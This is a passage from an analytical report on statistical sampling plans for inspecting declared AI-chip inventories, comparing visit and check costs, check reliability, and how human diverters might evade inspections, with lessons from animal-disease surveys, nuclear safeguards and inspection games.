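Surveyors often fix this chance in advance instead. In an example from epiR, another R package, a disease infects 0.5% of herds and 5% of the animals in each infected herd. The example sets the chance of discovery at 95% both for each infected herd and for the whole survey, which requires testing 66 animals in each of 622 herds. Testing 66 per herd would be cheapest only if visiting a herd cost about 370 times as much as testing an animal. At the chip example's ratio of 60, testing 37 per herd would be cheapest, and testing 66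 would cost about 12% more.

Paying inspectors by the day changes the best split again. If a one-day visit costs $3,000 and leaves time for 20 checks, stopping at seven saves nothing. Inspectors would make 20 checks at each of 74 facilities, for $222,000. The extra checks would also make them more likely to discover smaller losses.

### When the number of visits is capped

A quota on inspections can make the target impossible to reach. With 40 visits, there is a 32% chance that inspectors visit none of the five affected facilities, in which case no number of checks at the other facilities can detect the violation. The detection probability therefore can't exceed about 68%.

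| Checks at each of 40 facilities | Detection probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | $122,000 |
| 7 | 66% | $134,000 |
| 20 | 68% | $160,000 |
| 90 | 68% | $300,000 |

The last $140,000 of the $300,000 adds almost nothing to the chance of detecting the violation. Without a cap, the same $300,000 would pay for seven checks at each of 89 facilities and give a 94% chance of detection. With a New START-style quota of 18 visits, that chance would be at most 38%.

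When visits are capped, deeper checks help more if each facility is missing only a few chips. If five facilities were each missing 5%, checking 90 chips at each inspected facility instead of 34 would raise the detection probability from 60% to 67%. The inspectorate may as well spend the money on checking more chips, since it can't make more visits, but the detection probability can't exceed 68% however many it checks.

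A shortage of inspectors could cap the number of visits even without a treaty quota. Ausvet's least-cost calculator has an optional limit on tests per herd, but its listed inputs include no limit on the number of herds. An inspectorate with a visit quota would have to check for itself whether the recommended plan stays within the quota.

*Chronic wasting disease (CWD) in cervids* describes a scheme for testing deer that appears to get round this limit. It tests 30 animals in each of up to 100 areas, and countries with fewer than 100 areas must test more animals in each. The scheme works if surveyors visit every area, because they will then visit any infected area. It does not help chip inspectors who may visit only 40 of 200 facilities.

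The deer scheme also aims for a 95% chance of detecting a disease that infects 0.1% of all animals, which 3,000 independent tests would provide. But if the country had many areas and the disease were confined to 1% of them, with 10% of the animals in those areas infected, the chance would be only about 62% because the tests would cover too few areas.

Repeating a capped round of inspections helps if the violation lasts. Visiting 40 facilities this year and a different 40 next year would give a 92% chance of detecting it by the end of the second year. Detection in the second year may be too late for an agreement meant to stop a training run that takes months.

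Inspectors can also get more from a limited number of visits by targeting the riskiest facilities. Kopacka's package can divide herds into groups by risk, and testing only the riskiest group requires the smallest sample. Suppose 50 of the 200 data centres are each five times as likely as the others to be affected. Spending all 40 visits on those 50 would raise the ceiling from 68% to about 97%. If the risk ranking were worthless, the ceiling would stay at 68%. If a diverter knew the ranking and used only the other 150 facilities, the inspectors would find nothing.

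### Who should decide what to look for

An agreement could specify how many facilities inspectors visit and how many chips they check, or it could specify the violation they must be able to detect and let them choose the method. The MATRIX project (2022), which develops guidelines for food-safety controls, calls the second approach an output-based standard. Cameron describes how the international rules for aquatic diseases adopted this approach, replacing tables of sample sizes with a required level of confidence. An output-based standard suits chip inspections because the best split will change as inspectors learn what visits cost.

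*Animal Health Surveillance* (2022), a standard from the World Organisation for Animal Health, notes that the confidence a survey provides depends on the assumed prevalence, or design prevalence. Cameron gives the example of a batch of young shrimp tested for a virus. If the design prevalence is 50%, almost half the batch could still be infected after a clean result.

Whoever sets P and f can therefore reduce the effort a survey takes by assuming that any violation would be large. The operators and governments under inspection have an interest in doing so, so the parties relying on the result should set P and f instead. These would be the other member states under a treaty, or BIS under export controls. They could state the smallest loss they need to detect and the detection probability they want, and the inspectorate would then choose the depth of the checks.

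Dividing that loss into P and f is harder. For animals, Cameron bases the share infected within a farm on biology, suggesting 1% to 5% for infections that spread slowly and more for contagious ones. The share of farms infected is a judgement about tolerable risk, and Cameron recommends 1% as a default because 0.1% would require massive surveys. In an example about ornamental fish, infected premises abroad usually have the disease in at least 80% of their tanks, but the survey assumes 50% to be safe.

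For chips, f depends on what a diverter decides to take, not on a biological process that spreads from rack to rack. The 37% shortfall in the Megaspeed audit is some evidence about smuggling for profit, but it shouldn't be used as the design value just because it was measured.

epiR's documentation makes this distinction explicitly: a design prevalence is a fixed threshold, unrelated to how much disease there actually is. Practice is less tidy. *A meta-analysis-guided sampling plan*, a recent plan for 14 animal diseases in India, uses the Cameron and Baldock formulas but feeds them the average prevalence found by earlier studies. Where a disease is rarer than average, such a survey would have less than the intended chance of finding it.

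One reason to assume large violations is that a frontier training run needs a great many chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits would probably suffice for this reason. This supports a high threshold for the total number of missing chips. It doesn't show that the losses would be large at each facility, since a secret data centre could collect its chips from many declared ones.

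Percentages also stop making sense in small facilities, because a 1% loss at a front company with 60 declared chips would be less than one chip. Greiner and Dekker (2005), in *On the surveillance for animal diseases in small herds*, define a herd as small if it has fewer than 2/f animals, where f is the infected share of the herd, so that only one infected animal is expected. They treat small herds as a separate group and calculate how many of them to visit. With f at 1%, any facility with fewer than 200 chips would count as small. A standard for chips could instead set a minimum number of missing chips, which Ausvet's calculator already allows.

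The plan of seven checks at 76 facilities has a 90% detection probability only for the pattern it assumes. The same 10,000 missing chips could be spread differently:

| Where the 10,000 chips are missing from | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| 50 from every facility | over 99% |
| 500 from each of 20 | 99% |
| 1,000 from each of ten | 97% |
| 2,000 from each of five | 90% |
| All 5,000 from each of two | 62% |

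For a fixed total loss, the dangerous mistake is assuming that too many facilities are affected. If two facilities had lost everything, inspectors would need 137 visits to restore the 90% chance of detection, and extra checks at the original 76 would be wasted.

Overestimating f is dangerous when the total is smaller than expected. If the five facilities were each missing 5% of their chips instead of 40%, the plan would have only a 46% chance of detecting the loss. Slightly deeper checks would reduce this risk at low cost. Making 20 checks at each of 74 facilities would raise the chance to 74% and cost about $41,000 more at the straight-line prices.

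## Racks, serial numbers and the quality of each check

Seven checks at a facility can mean one chip in each of seven racks or seven chips in a single rack. In the earlier calculations, this choice didn't arise because inspectors were assumed to draw chips at random from the facility's whole list. That works because, as Johnson (2025) explains in *Three Stage Sampling*, clustering at some level matters only if the sampler picks clusters at that level. But random draws are awkward with newer hardware because a technician has to open every rack that holds a selected chip. With 72 chips to a rack, a 5,000-chip facility has about 70 racks, and seven random chips will nearly always be in six or seven different ones.

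### Facilities, racks and chips

Suppose it costs $40 to have a rack opened and $10 to read each serial number inside it. The first chip in a rack then costs the usual $50, and each further chip costs $10. If inspectors visit n facilities, open a racks at each and read b serial numbers per rack, the depth m is a × b and the round costs

C = n·c₁ + n·a·c_open + n·a·b·c_read

The variance of the estimated missing share also has three parts. V_F measures how much the missing share varies between facilities, V_R how much it varies between racks at the same facility, and V_C how much chips in the same rack differ from each other. As Johnson derives it, ignoring the limited number of facilities and racks,

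variance = V_F/n + V_R/(n·a) + V_C/(n·a·b)

The best numbers follow the same square-root pattern as in two-stage sampling:

b = √[(c_open/c_read) × (V_C/V_R)]

a = √[(c₁/c_open) × (V_R/V_F)]

The optimal number of racks per facility and of serial numbers per rack are each the square root of the product of a cost ratio and a variance ratio. The budget then determines n, the number of facilities. Headrick and Zumbo's *On Optimizing Multi-Level Designs* (2005) gives the solution for any number of stages, and *clusOpt3*, an R function by Valliant, Dever and Kreuter, calculates it for three.

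The price of a visit doesn't appear in the formula for b, so an expensive flight is a reason to open more racks but not to read more chips in each one. In the best plan, each stage's share of the budget equals its share of the variance, which makes the plan easy to check afterwards. If visits took half the budget but differences between facilities caused nearly all the variance, the inspectorate should have visited more facilities.

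Headrick and Zumbo give a medical example in which a repeat measurement on a patient costs $50 and a duplicate of that measurement costs $10. The duplicates agree so closely that the best plan takes only one reading each time. Chips in a rack are like these duplicates if they tend to disappear together.

### Whole racks or single chips

In the central case, five of the 200 facilities are each missing 40% of their chips, so V_F is 0.0039. The other 0.006 of the variance lies within facilities, and how it divides between racks and chips depends on how the chips were removed. The table shows the best plan for three possibilities and the extra cost of using either of two fixed plans instead. These are new calculations using the $40 and $10 prices.

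| How each affected facility lost 40% of its chips | Best plan per facility | Extra cost of ten racks, one chip each | Extra cost of one rack, 22 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the chips in 40% of the racks | Ten racks, one chip each | 0% | 105% |
| 60% of the chips in two thirds of the racks | Six racks, three chips each | 3% | 30% |
| Single chips at random from every rack | One rack, 22 chips | 16% | 0% |

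If someone removes chips a whole rack at a time, checking a second serial number in the same rack adds no information. If someone instead removes individual chips from throughout the building, any rack is a representative sample of the facility, and reading more chips in an open rack takes less effort than opening another.

Opening more racks is safer when the pattern is unknown. Checking one chip in each of ten racks adds at most 16% to the cost, while opening only one rack can double it.

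If single chips were missing at random, inspectors could read ten chips in one rack at each of 74 facilities and have a 90% chance of detecting the violation, for about $232,000. Opening seven racks at each of 76 facilities costs $255,000. But if whole racks were missing, the cheaper plan's chance of detection would fall to 55%, because inspectors opening one rack at an affected facility would pick an affected rack only 40% of the time. Saving $23,000 isn't worth that risk.

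Racks of the same model hold the same number of chips, so inspectors can give each an equal chance of selection. At a facility that mixes 32-chip and 72-chip racks, they should pick racks in proportion to the number of chips. Valliant, Dever and Kreuter (2026), in *Variance Component Estimation in Multistage Sampling*, illustrate the difference with census data from a Maryland county. Their measure of clustering was 0.123 when they gave census tracts of very different sizes an equal chance of selection, but 0.006 when they selected tracts in proportion to population.

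As before, all of this applies only if a count from the aisle would not reveal the loss.

### What each kind of check reveals

Nuclear inspectors begin with simple methods too. Baker describes them looking, counting, measuring with tape and tipping cans to judge their weight. They use weight sensors, radiation detectors and laboratory samples to detect subtler violations, such as dummy items or small amounts removed from many cans. An IAEA statistical manual makes a similar division, with one kind of tester for large defects and another for medium ones.

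A chip inspector can choose from at least five kinds of check. The costs below are rough assumptions based on an inspector's time at $170 an hour.

| Check | Cost to the inspectorate | What it can reveal | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting racks | $50 for the whole facility | Missing or empty racks | Chips removed from inside a rack, or replicas |
| Reading labels | $50 for the first chip in a rack, then $10 each | A missing chip or a wrong serial number | A forged label |
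| Querying management software | $50 for the whole facility | Chips that the operator's own system no longer lists | A falsified list |
| Confirming that equipment runs | $85 per server | Replicas that don't work | A working but different chip |
| Cryptographic attestation | $150 per chip, on top of the label check | Replicas and substituted chips | A stolen key, or a distant chip that answers over the network |

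The software query covers 5,000 chips with the same effort as one label check, but it relies on evidence that the operator controls. CSET judged methods by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and ranked inventory-management tools as less robust than signal-timing checks.

Labels are a little better, because the inspector sees the object itself, but a label can be on the wrong object. The Super Micro indictment alleged thousands of replica servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. One of the three men pleaded guilty in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

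Checking that a server runs would expose a hollow replica, but it wouldn't show that the chip inside is the one on the register, because an older or cheaper chip would also run.

Avellar and Grunewald think someone may be able to forge serial numbers, and they suggest attestation as a stronger but slower follow-up to reading them. Each advanced AI chip contains its own secret cryptographic key, which someone can't get by copying the chip's label. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records.

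Checking a chip by its cryptographic signature has two weaknesses. First, anyone who extracted the chip's key could impersonate the chip, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main problem with on-chip location checks. They expect that chips would need better protection against tampering before states could rely on such checks. Second, a valid signature proves that the chip exists and has power, but not that it is in the room. The machine in front of the inspector could pass the question to a diverted chip elsewhere and relay the answer. Inspectors can prevent this by disconnecting the machine from outside networks during the test, which is one reason for allowing most of an hour per chip.

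### When checks miss

Check sensitivity, s, is the chance that checking a missing or substituted chip reveals the problem. The earlier detection plans used s = 1. If s is lower, the effect on detection depends on whether checks at the same facility fail independently or together.

Suppose first that misses are independent, as when a tired inspector misreads the occasional digit. A random check then reveals a problem with probability s × f, and the chance of discovery at an affected facility is

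1 − (1 − sf)^m

Now suppose that a single deception either defeats every check at the facility or defeats none of them. The chance of discovery becomes

s × [1 − (1 − f)^m]

The part in brackets can't exceed 1, so no number of checks can raise the result above s. Here are both versions for a facility missing 40% of its chips, with s at 0.5:

| Checks at the facility | Chance of discovery if misses are independent | Chance of discovery if one deception defeats every check |
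|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | 79% | 49% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

An inspector who makes only one check can't tell the two situations apart. With 20 checks, the formula for independent checks gives a probability of detection near 100%, but the real probability may be no higher than 50%.

For deliberate diversion, the second formula is probably more accurate. An operator who orders replicas is likely to buy them from one supplier and label them the same way, so an inspector fooled by the first will probably be fooled by the rest. Animal-disease surveys have less of this problem because infected animals don't deliberately evade detection.

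### Better checks or more checks

If misses are independent, extra checks can make up for poor ones. Going from seven to 13 checks per facility raises the chance of discovery from 79% to about 95% and adds only $300 to each visit. With seven checks, raising s from 0.5 to 0.95 would be worthwhile only if each check cost less than about $155.

Better checks are worth far more if one deception can defeat them all. With s at 0.5 and seven $50 checks per facility, the chance of discovery at an affected facility is 49%. Inspectors would have to visit 152 of the 200 facilities to have a 90% chance of detecting the violation, which would cost about $509,000. Raising s to 0.95 would cut the number of facilities they have to visit to 80.

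The inspectorate could then spend $509,000/80, or $6,365, on each visit without exceeding the original budget. Subtracting $3,000 for the visit itself leaves $3,365 for seven checks, so the better check saves money if it costs less than about $480. Because one good check can replace several poor ones, this limit would rise to about $710 if the inspectorate also reduced the number of checks to three.

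At the assumed prices, reading a chip's label and testing its key would cost $200, well below either limit. Using that check for all seven chips would cut the total by almost a third, to $352,000.

That saving depends on the deception succeeding or failing independently at each facility. If all five used the same replicas, and inspectors either recognised them everywhere or nowhere, the detection probability for the whole round could not exceed s. With s at 0.5, a 90% detection probability would be impossible even if inspectors visited every facility. With s at 0.95, reaching 90% would take 91 visits instead of 80.

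The values 0.5 and 0.95 are illustrative. An inspectorate could estimate its own by hiding replicas among genuine servers in a training hall and counting how many its staff find. The exercise should use several types of replica, since even a hundred copies of one type would test staff against only one kind of deception.

### Screening many chips and confirming a few

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors screen chips by reading serial numbers, then use the more expensive test, attestation, to confirm only some of them. How well this works depends on which chips go on to attestation.

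If inspectors run the second test only on chips that fail the initial screen, they will weed out false alarms but miss replicas good enough to pass it. They must therefore also run the second test on some of the chips that pass, which they should choose at random.

Suppose replicas defeat the label check at half of the affected facilities, and the further test exposes them at 90% of those. Inspectors read seven labels per facility, and the further test adds $150 for each chip they confirm:

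| Chips confirmed, out of seven | Chance of discovery at an affected facility | Visits for 90% detection | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 152 | $509,000 |
| 4 | 88% | 84 | $332,000 |
| 7 | 92% | 80 | $352,000 |

Confirming four of the seven costs slightly less than confirming all of them, but the difference is small enough that an inspectorate might prefer the simpler rule of confirming all seven. Skipping confirmation costs much more than either.

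If the registry is a year behind on repairs, screening a whole facility through its management software would turn up about 22 mismatches among 5,000 serial numbers. Inspectors could not open a rack for each mismatch at every facility, but they could compare the mismatches with repair records and investigate facilities with far more than 22. A diverter who had removed 2,000 chips would have to falsify the software's list of serial numbers to avoid standing out, and the random confirmations would then test that list.

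Seals can save inspectors from repeating a full check. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors put stored material in tamper-evident containers so that they don't have to measure it again at every visit. An inspector who had confirmed the chips in a rack could seal it, and next year's inspector could check one seal instead of 72 chips. The main obstacle is maintenance. At the 0.45% replacement rate, technicians would have to open about 28% of racks within a year to replace a chip, and they would open others to fix cables, memory or cooling. Most seals might still last long enough to be useful.

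### Going deeper after an anomaly

The inspectorate can plan seven checks for each visit and add more if one turns up a problem. Nuclear inspectors already treat a discrepancy as the start of an inquiry. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* describes the IAEA's usual procedure, in which a measured value that differs from the declared value by more than a set threshold triggers an alarm, and inspectors then look for the cause. Stewart and Schneider, in *Verification Sampling Techniques in a Safeguards Situation*, describe an inquiry in which inspectors look for evidence of diversion and for attempts to conceal it.

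When a chip is missing, inspectors first need to establish whether it simply broke. Ten more random checks will usually settle this. They have a 99% chance of finding at least one more missing chip at a facility missing 40% of its chips, but about a 4% chance at an honest facility with a year of unrecorded repairs.

Making ten more checks after each anomaly costs very little, because anomalies are rare at honest facilities. In 532 checks, seven at each of 76 facilities, inspectors would find two or three unrecorded repairs. Following up on those with ten checks each would add about $1,200 to a round that costs $255,000. Making 17 checks at every facility from the start would add $38,000.

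The extra checks should also be harder to fool. If one label is wrong, ten others may look right only because they were forged more carefully. Inspectors could instead have several chips sign a random number and test whether the neighbouring machines run. They should also open other racks, because if a whole rack was swapped, it could fail every check while the next one passes.

If inspectors do extra checks only when one of the first seven looks abnormal, those checks can't catch a deception that all seven miss. With s at 0.5 and one deception covering the whole facility, about half of the affected facilities would pass the first stage and never get a closer look. Inspectors therefore have to do the random confirmations at every facility, including those where nothing seems wrong.

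Checking some facilities more deeply also distorts the estimate of the share of chips missing overall if inspectors pool all their results. Suppose they make seven planned checks at each of 76 facilities, two of which are missing 40% of their chips, and add 100 checks at each of those two. About 86 of the 732 chips they check would be missing, or 12%, when the true share across the inventory is 1%. Using only the planned checks would give an estimate close to 1%. The extra checks should be used separately, to estimate how much each of the two facilities has lost.

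## How a diverter can respond to a known split

The detection plans so far assumed that diverters choose a pattern of losses before inspectors choose their split, but the order could easily be reversed. A treaty or an approved audit plan might state how many facilities inspectors visit and how many chips they check at each. Even if neither did, operators could work out the numbers by comparing their inspections. A diverter who knows both numbers can choose the pattern that inspectors are least likely to find.

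### Three ways to spend $250,000

Suppose the diverter in the running example wants 10,000 chips. The diverter could empty two facilities, take 40% of the chips from each of five, or take 1% from each of the 200. The table compares three rounds of inspections that each cost about $250,000. The figures are new calculations and assume, as before, that a check always reveals a missing chip.

| Round | All the chips at two facilities | 40% at five facilities | 1% at all 200 |
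|---|---|---|---|
| 76 facilities, 6 checks at each | 62% | 90% | 99% |
| 31 facilities, 100 checks at each | 29% | 57% | nearly 100% |
| 82 facilities, 1 check at each | 65% | 59% | 56% |

A diverter facing the six-check round would empty two facilities and have a 38% chance of escaping. Emptying two facilities would have a 71% chance of escaping the 100-check round. Against the one-check round, the diverter would do best to take a few chips from every facility, because there is a 44% chance that none of the 82 checks would find a chip missing.

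The six-check round has the best worst case because the first few extra checks are cheap and very useful. Going from one check to six adds $250 to each visit, which cuts the number of affordable visits from 82 to 76. The inspectorate loses three percentage points against the emptied facilities but gains about 30 against the five-facility pattern and 43 against the thin one. Going from six checks to 100 adds another $4,700 to each visit, so the inspectorate can visit 45 fewer facilities. It loses 33 points against both concentrated patterns and gains one against the thin one.

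Extra checks at a facility don't help if the diverter has emptied it, because the first check already reveals the diversion. If the diverter needs only 5,000 chips and takes them all from one facility, the detection probability is exactly n/N, or 38% for the six-check round, 16% for the 100-check round and 41% for the one-check round.

### The best worst case

For this budget, the minimax depth, meaning the number of checks per facility with the best worst-case result, is lower than six. Two checks at each of 80 facilities would give a 64% chance of detection against two emptied facilities, 77% against the five-facility pattern and 80% against the thin pattern.

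No split of this budget can guarantee more than about a 65% chance of catching a diverter. Even with a single check per visit, $250,000 covers only 82 facilities, and a diverter who empties two at random will escape 35% of the time.

An inspectorate could also ignore facilities and draw 104 serial numbers at random from the whole registry. The chips would be in about 81 facilities, the round would cost about $250,000 on average, and the detection probability would be 65% for any pattern of diversion. Two-stage sampling therefore saves nothing against a fully informed diverter who can take chips from anywhere.

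The same is true at a higher target. Guaranteeing 90% against every pattern would take two checks at each of 137 facilities and cost about $425,000. That is nearly the same as the cost of the 229 random draws in the CNAS calculation, including visits, and two thirds more than the $255,000 needed when the diverter is known to use five facilities.

Even so, six checks are probably a better choice than two. The worst-case detection probability falls by only two points, while detection rises by 12 points against the five-facility pattern and by 19 against the thin one. Strict minimax makes sense only if the diverter knows the plan, understands it and is free to empty any two facilities. An inspectorate that doubts any of these conditions should accept the slightly lower worst case to get much better detection against other patterns.

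If facilities differ in size, the diverter can also choose which sizes to target. Suppose one site holds 10,000 chips and inspectors visit 76 of the 200 facilities with equal probability. Emptying that site carries a 38% risk. If inspectors instead choose facilities with probability proportional to size, the risk doubles to 76%. The diverter could then lower the risk to about 53% by emptying 100 facilities of 100 chips each, but would need to control all 100.

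### Inspection games

Game theorists have studied such contests since the early 1960s. An inspection game has two players, an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who may gain by breaking a rule. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) is probably the first published example, according to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020). Dresher's inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use on items from an assembly line or on seismic events that might be nuclear tests. Dresher's starting point was that a violator may tamper with the population being sampled to lower the chance of detection.

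In the simplest case for chips, a diverter empties one of two facilities and an inspector can visit only one. If the inspector always visits the first, the diverter empties the second. The inspector's best strategy is to toss a coin, which gives a 50% chance of detection whatever the diverter does. Choosing at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. For 200 equal facilities, it means giving each one the same chance of a visit and keeping the draw secret until the inspectors set out.

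In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004) asked how an inspector should divide a fixed amount of effort between two inspectees. They found that the inspector should spread the effort over both if each extra unit raises the chance of detection by less than the last, but should pick one inspectee at random and put all the effort there if each extra unit raises it by more.

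Chip inspections have both a fixed entry cost and diminishing returns. The first $3,000 spent on a facility only pays for access, so spreading $250,000 evenly over 200 facilities would give each one $1,250 and reveal nothing. This favors concentrating the budget on a random selection of facilities. Once the inspector is inside, the first few checks are worth far more than later ones, which favors moving on quickly. Together, these considerations favor a moderate number of checks at as many random facilities as the budget allows, although Avenhaus and Kilgour did not study chips.

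A violator can also gain more at some sites than at others. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) models an inspector who divides a budget over any number of sites, with a limit on the effort at each. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own plan alone, the inspector concentrates on the most tempting sites until they are no more tempting than the next one down. The least tempting sites may get no inspections.

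Their model also produces a paradox, in which a larger inspection budget can reduce the share of violations caught. In an invented example, a violator expects to gain 10 at a large site or 6 at a small one, and every 10% chance of inspection lowers the expected gain by 1. If the budget allows a 40% chance of inspection at the large site and none at the small one, both sites are worth 6. With a slightly smaller budget, the violator always chooses the large site and the inspector catches about 40% of violations. With a slightly larger one, the violator divides violations equally between the sites and the inspector catches only about 20%, although the violator is no better off. An agency judged by the number of diversions it catches could therefore seem to be failing when it has only pushed diverters towards less valuable targets.

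### A cheater who knows the plan

The closest published precedent for the three-round comparison is a study of missile shelters, *A Comparison of the Characteristics of Three Sampling Schemes* (Berinati and Henry, 1980). The United States planned to hide 200 MX missiles among thousands of shelters, and Soviet inspectors would have needed assurance that there were no more than 200. Berinati and Henry assumed 4,000 shelters and, for one of the schemes, put them in 200 groups of 20 with one legal missile per group. They let a cheater who knew the inspection plan choose how many groups to hide extra missiles in.

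Under that scheme, inspectors open one shelter in each of a sample of groups. If they find a missile, they open more shelters in the same group to look for a second one. Of the options that Berinati and Henry tried, opening 11 of the remaining 19 shelters worked best, better than opening all 19. In one of their examples, 40 illegal missiles are in four groups and inspectors sample 15 groups. Opening four more shelters wherever they find a missile gives a 15.1% chance of detection and requires opening about 19 shelters in total. Opening all the remaining shelters in those groups raises the chance to only 15.6% and requires opening 32 in total.

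The cheater's best reply was to pack the illegal missiles into as few groups as possible when inspectors could open fewer than about 70 shelters, but to add just one missile to each of many groups when they could open more than about 80. A split that is safe at one budget may therefore have a different weak point at another, and an inspectorate should repeat the worst-case calculation whenever its budget changes.

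A simple random sample of shelters beat the group scheme throughout the range that Berinati and Henry studied. However, they measured effort in shelters opened and considered the distance between shelters separately, without quantifying the effort it adds. The random sample would look less attractive if reaching each extra group took as much effort as opening 60 shelters.

Although the inspectors in that study were looking for extra missiles rather than missing chips, the cheater in both problems can spread a violation across many sites or concentrate it at a few. Many other inspection games leave this choice out. Deutsch and colleagues limit the violator to one violation in total across all sites, and Avenhaus and Krieger's analysis of several facilities assumes that the operator starts one illegal activity at one of them. Such models can show which facilities to favour, but not how many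 chips to check when a diverter can use 200 facilities at once.

### Detecting and deterring

A 62% chance of detection might be enough to prevent diversion or far too low, depending on what the diverter stands to gain and lose. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the basic condition. The inspectee gets nothing for obeying the rule, gains d from an undetected violation and loses b if inspectors detect it. With a detection probability of D, the expected result of a violation is (1 − D)d − Db. The inspectee will obey the rule if this is negative, which means

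d/b < D/(1 − D)

A diverter who can choose the pattern will pick the one with the lowest detection probability in each row of the first table. If diverting 10,000 chips is worth $100 million, the penalty needed to deter this must exceed about $62 million for the six-check round, $78 million for the one-check round and $249 million for the 100-check round. So the depth of inspections partly determines how harsh the penalties must be.

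Smaller diversions can be harder to deter. Suppose each emptied facility is worth $50 million to the diverter and the penalty is the same however many chips are missing. Under the six-check round, a penalty of $62 million would deter a diverter from emptying two facilities. Emptying one carries only a 38% risk of being caught, so deterring it would take a penalty of $82 million. An inspectorate that plans only for a threshold of 10,000 chips could miss that smaller diversions may need a larger penalty.

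These calculations treat the gain and the penalty as known sums of money. That is plausible for a smuggler who faces fines and the loss of future supplies, but much less so for a government that breaks a treaty to get ahead in AI. Shavit models the chip owner as an adversary who breaks the rule only if it can still appear compliant. Such an owner cares a great deal about being detected, so a moderate chance of detection might be enough to deter it. A government that expected to finish its training run before anyone could respond might not care about detection at all.

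An inspectorate can publish its breadth and depth, provided it keeps the list of facilities secret and the numbers are high enough to deter. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) describes "leadership", in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. In the version that Avenhaus works through, inspections sometimes raise false alarms. If both sides choose at the same moment, the inspectee breaks the rule some of the time, but if the inspector first makes a credible announcement, the inspectee's best reply can be to obey.

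A fixed yearly quota of inspections can stop deterring violations before the year ends. In *Recursive inspection games*, von Stengel (2016) finds that an inspectee facing an announced random schedule acts legally as long as inspections remain. A quota of 18 visits a year would therefore lose its effect if inspectors made the eighteenth in October, since the inspected state would know that nobody could come until January. Holding one visit back until the end of December would avoid this at no extra cost.

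### Varying the depth

In the model used so far, inspectors do worse if they also make the number of checks unpredictable. Suppose they toss a coin at each facility to decide whether to check one chip or 11, an average of six. At a facility missing 40% of its chips, the chance of discovery is 70%, compared with 95% for a constant six. Checking 11 chips instead of six raises the chance only to just over 99%, while checking one lowers it to 40%.

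The inspectorate could instead vary the depth of whole rounds, so that the diverter doesn't know how deep the next one will be. Making one check per facility in 80% of rounds and six in the rest would raise the worst case to about 65%. That is three percentage points higher than always making six checks and barely higher than always making two.

Varying the number of checks unpredictably is more useful against an operator who prepares for the visit. An operator who knows that inspectors will name six chips could keep a few dozen good replicas ready and fit them with the right labels while the inspectors are signing in. Preparing for 100 checks would be much harder. If one visit in ten included 100 checks, the average visit would cost $470 more, and the same budget would cover about 66 facilities instead of 76. The chance of detection if two facilities had been emptied would fall from 62%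 to 55%.

A cheaper precaution is for inspectors to name the chips they will check one at a time, once they are in the data hall, without saying which is the last. The operator then can't prepare for a known list. If stopping a large training run for each check would cost too much, the inspectorate could name all the servers at once and watch them until it has checked them all.

### Moving chips between visits

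A diverter can also respond after inspections have begun. If inspectors never visit the same facility twice in a year, an operator knows after a visit that the building won't be inspected again until the next year, and can empty it. Drawing facilities afresh from the full list in each round removes that certainty, but slightly lowers the chance of finding a violation present from the start. With 40 visits in each of two years and five affected facilities, the detection probability falls from 92% to about 90%.

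An operator with several facilities might instead move chips to wherever the inspectors are going. Suppose a company declares ten facilities with 5,000 chips each but has sold 10,000 of the 50,000 chips. If inspectors visit one facility at a time and give a week's notice, the company can refill each facility before they arrive and could in principle pass all ten inspections.

Serial numbers make borrowing chips harder than borrowing unmarked goods, because the borrowed chips carry the wrong numbers. The company would have to forge labels or report the move as an ordinary transfer. Cryptographic attestation would expose forged labels, and inspectors could look for false transfers by comparing each facility's arrival and departure logs.

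Unannounced visits to several facilities on the same day give the company no time to refill an empty one. If inspectors visit four of the ten facilities this way, and two of the ten are empty, they have a 67% chance of visiting at least one empty facility. The inspectorate would need four teams at once. This would make sense mainly for operators with several facilities close together, since moving thousands of chips between continents takes long enough for inspectors to notice.

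Alternatively, rules could hold chips in place. Baker's minimum stay after each arrival would stop a company from using the same chips at one facility after another. Operators would also have to report transfers in advance, so that inspectors could visit the sending facility while the chips were still supposed to be there. The minimum stay would need to be longer than the usual gap between visits to the company's facilities. It would burden cloud companies that often rearrange their hardware, so it would need an exception for repairs, which a diverter would probably try to use.

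Avenhaus and Krieger's work on timing repeated visits to one facility includes the same trade-off between visits and checks. In one example, an operator has to break three of 100 seals to divert nuclear material, and the inspectorate wants to keep the expected time to detection to 2.9 months. It could do this with four visits a year and 40 seals checked at each, five visits with 28, six with 22 or seven with 18. Seven visits are cheapest when a visit costs less than six times as much as checking a seal, and four are cheapest when it costs more than 20 times as much. In the chip example, where a visit costs 60 times as much as a check, four visits with 40 checks each would cost $20,000, and seven with 18 each would cost $27,300.

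Two of their assumptions fit chips poorly. The first is that a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to find any violation, but nobody proposes a full annual count of AI chips. The second is that a violation stays visible once it has begun, so the inspectorate can announce its dates without harm. If an operator can borrow chips from another building for a day, announced dates would help it hide missing ones.

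### What limits the diverter

The worst-case calculations assume the diverter has complete freedom, which few real diverters have. Taking 50 chips from each of 200 facilities would require at least one accomplice in every building. If each accomplice had a 1% chance of giving the scheme away, there would be an 87% chance that someone did. Emptying two facilities might take 20 people, which would lower that chance to 18%. Many of the 200 facilities would also belong to rival companies with no reason to cooperate.

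A government could order operators to cooperate, which makes thin diversion more plausible under a treaty than in smuggling, but it would still have to trust about 200 site managers. Its best protection would be the repair backlog. If the registry were a year behind on repairs, the 456 checks in the six-check round would find about two chips missing because they had broken and four or five missing because the government had taken them. Inspectors would have reason to suspect diversion but no proof, so the 99% in the first table holds only if operators can produce each broken chip or a record of its disposal.

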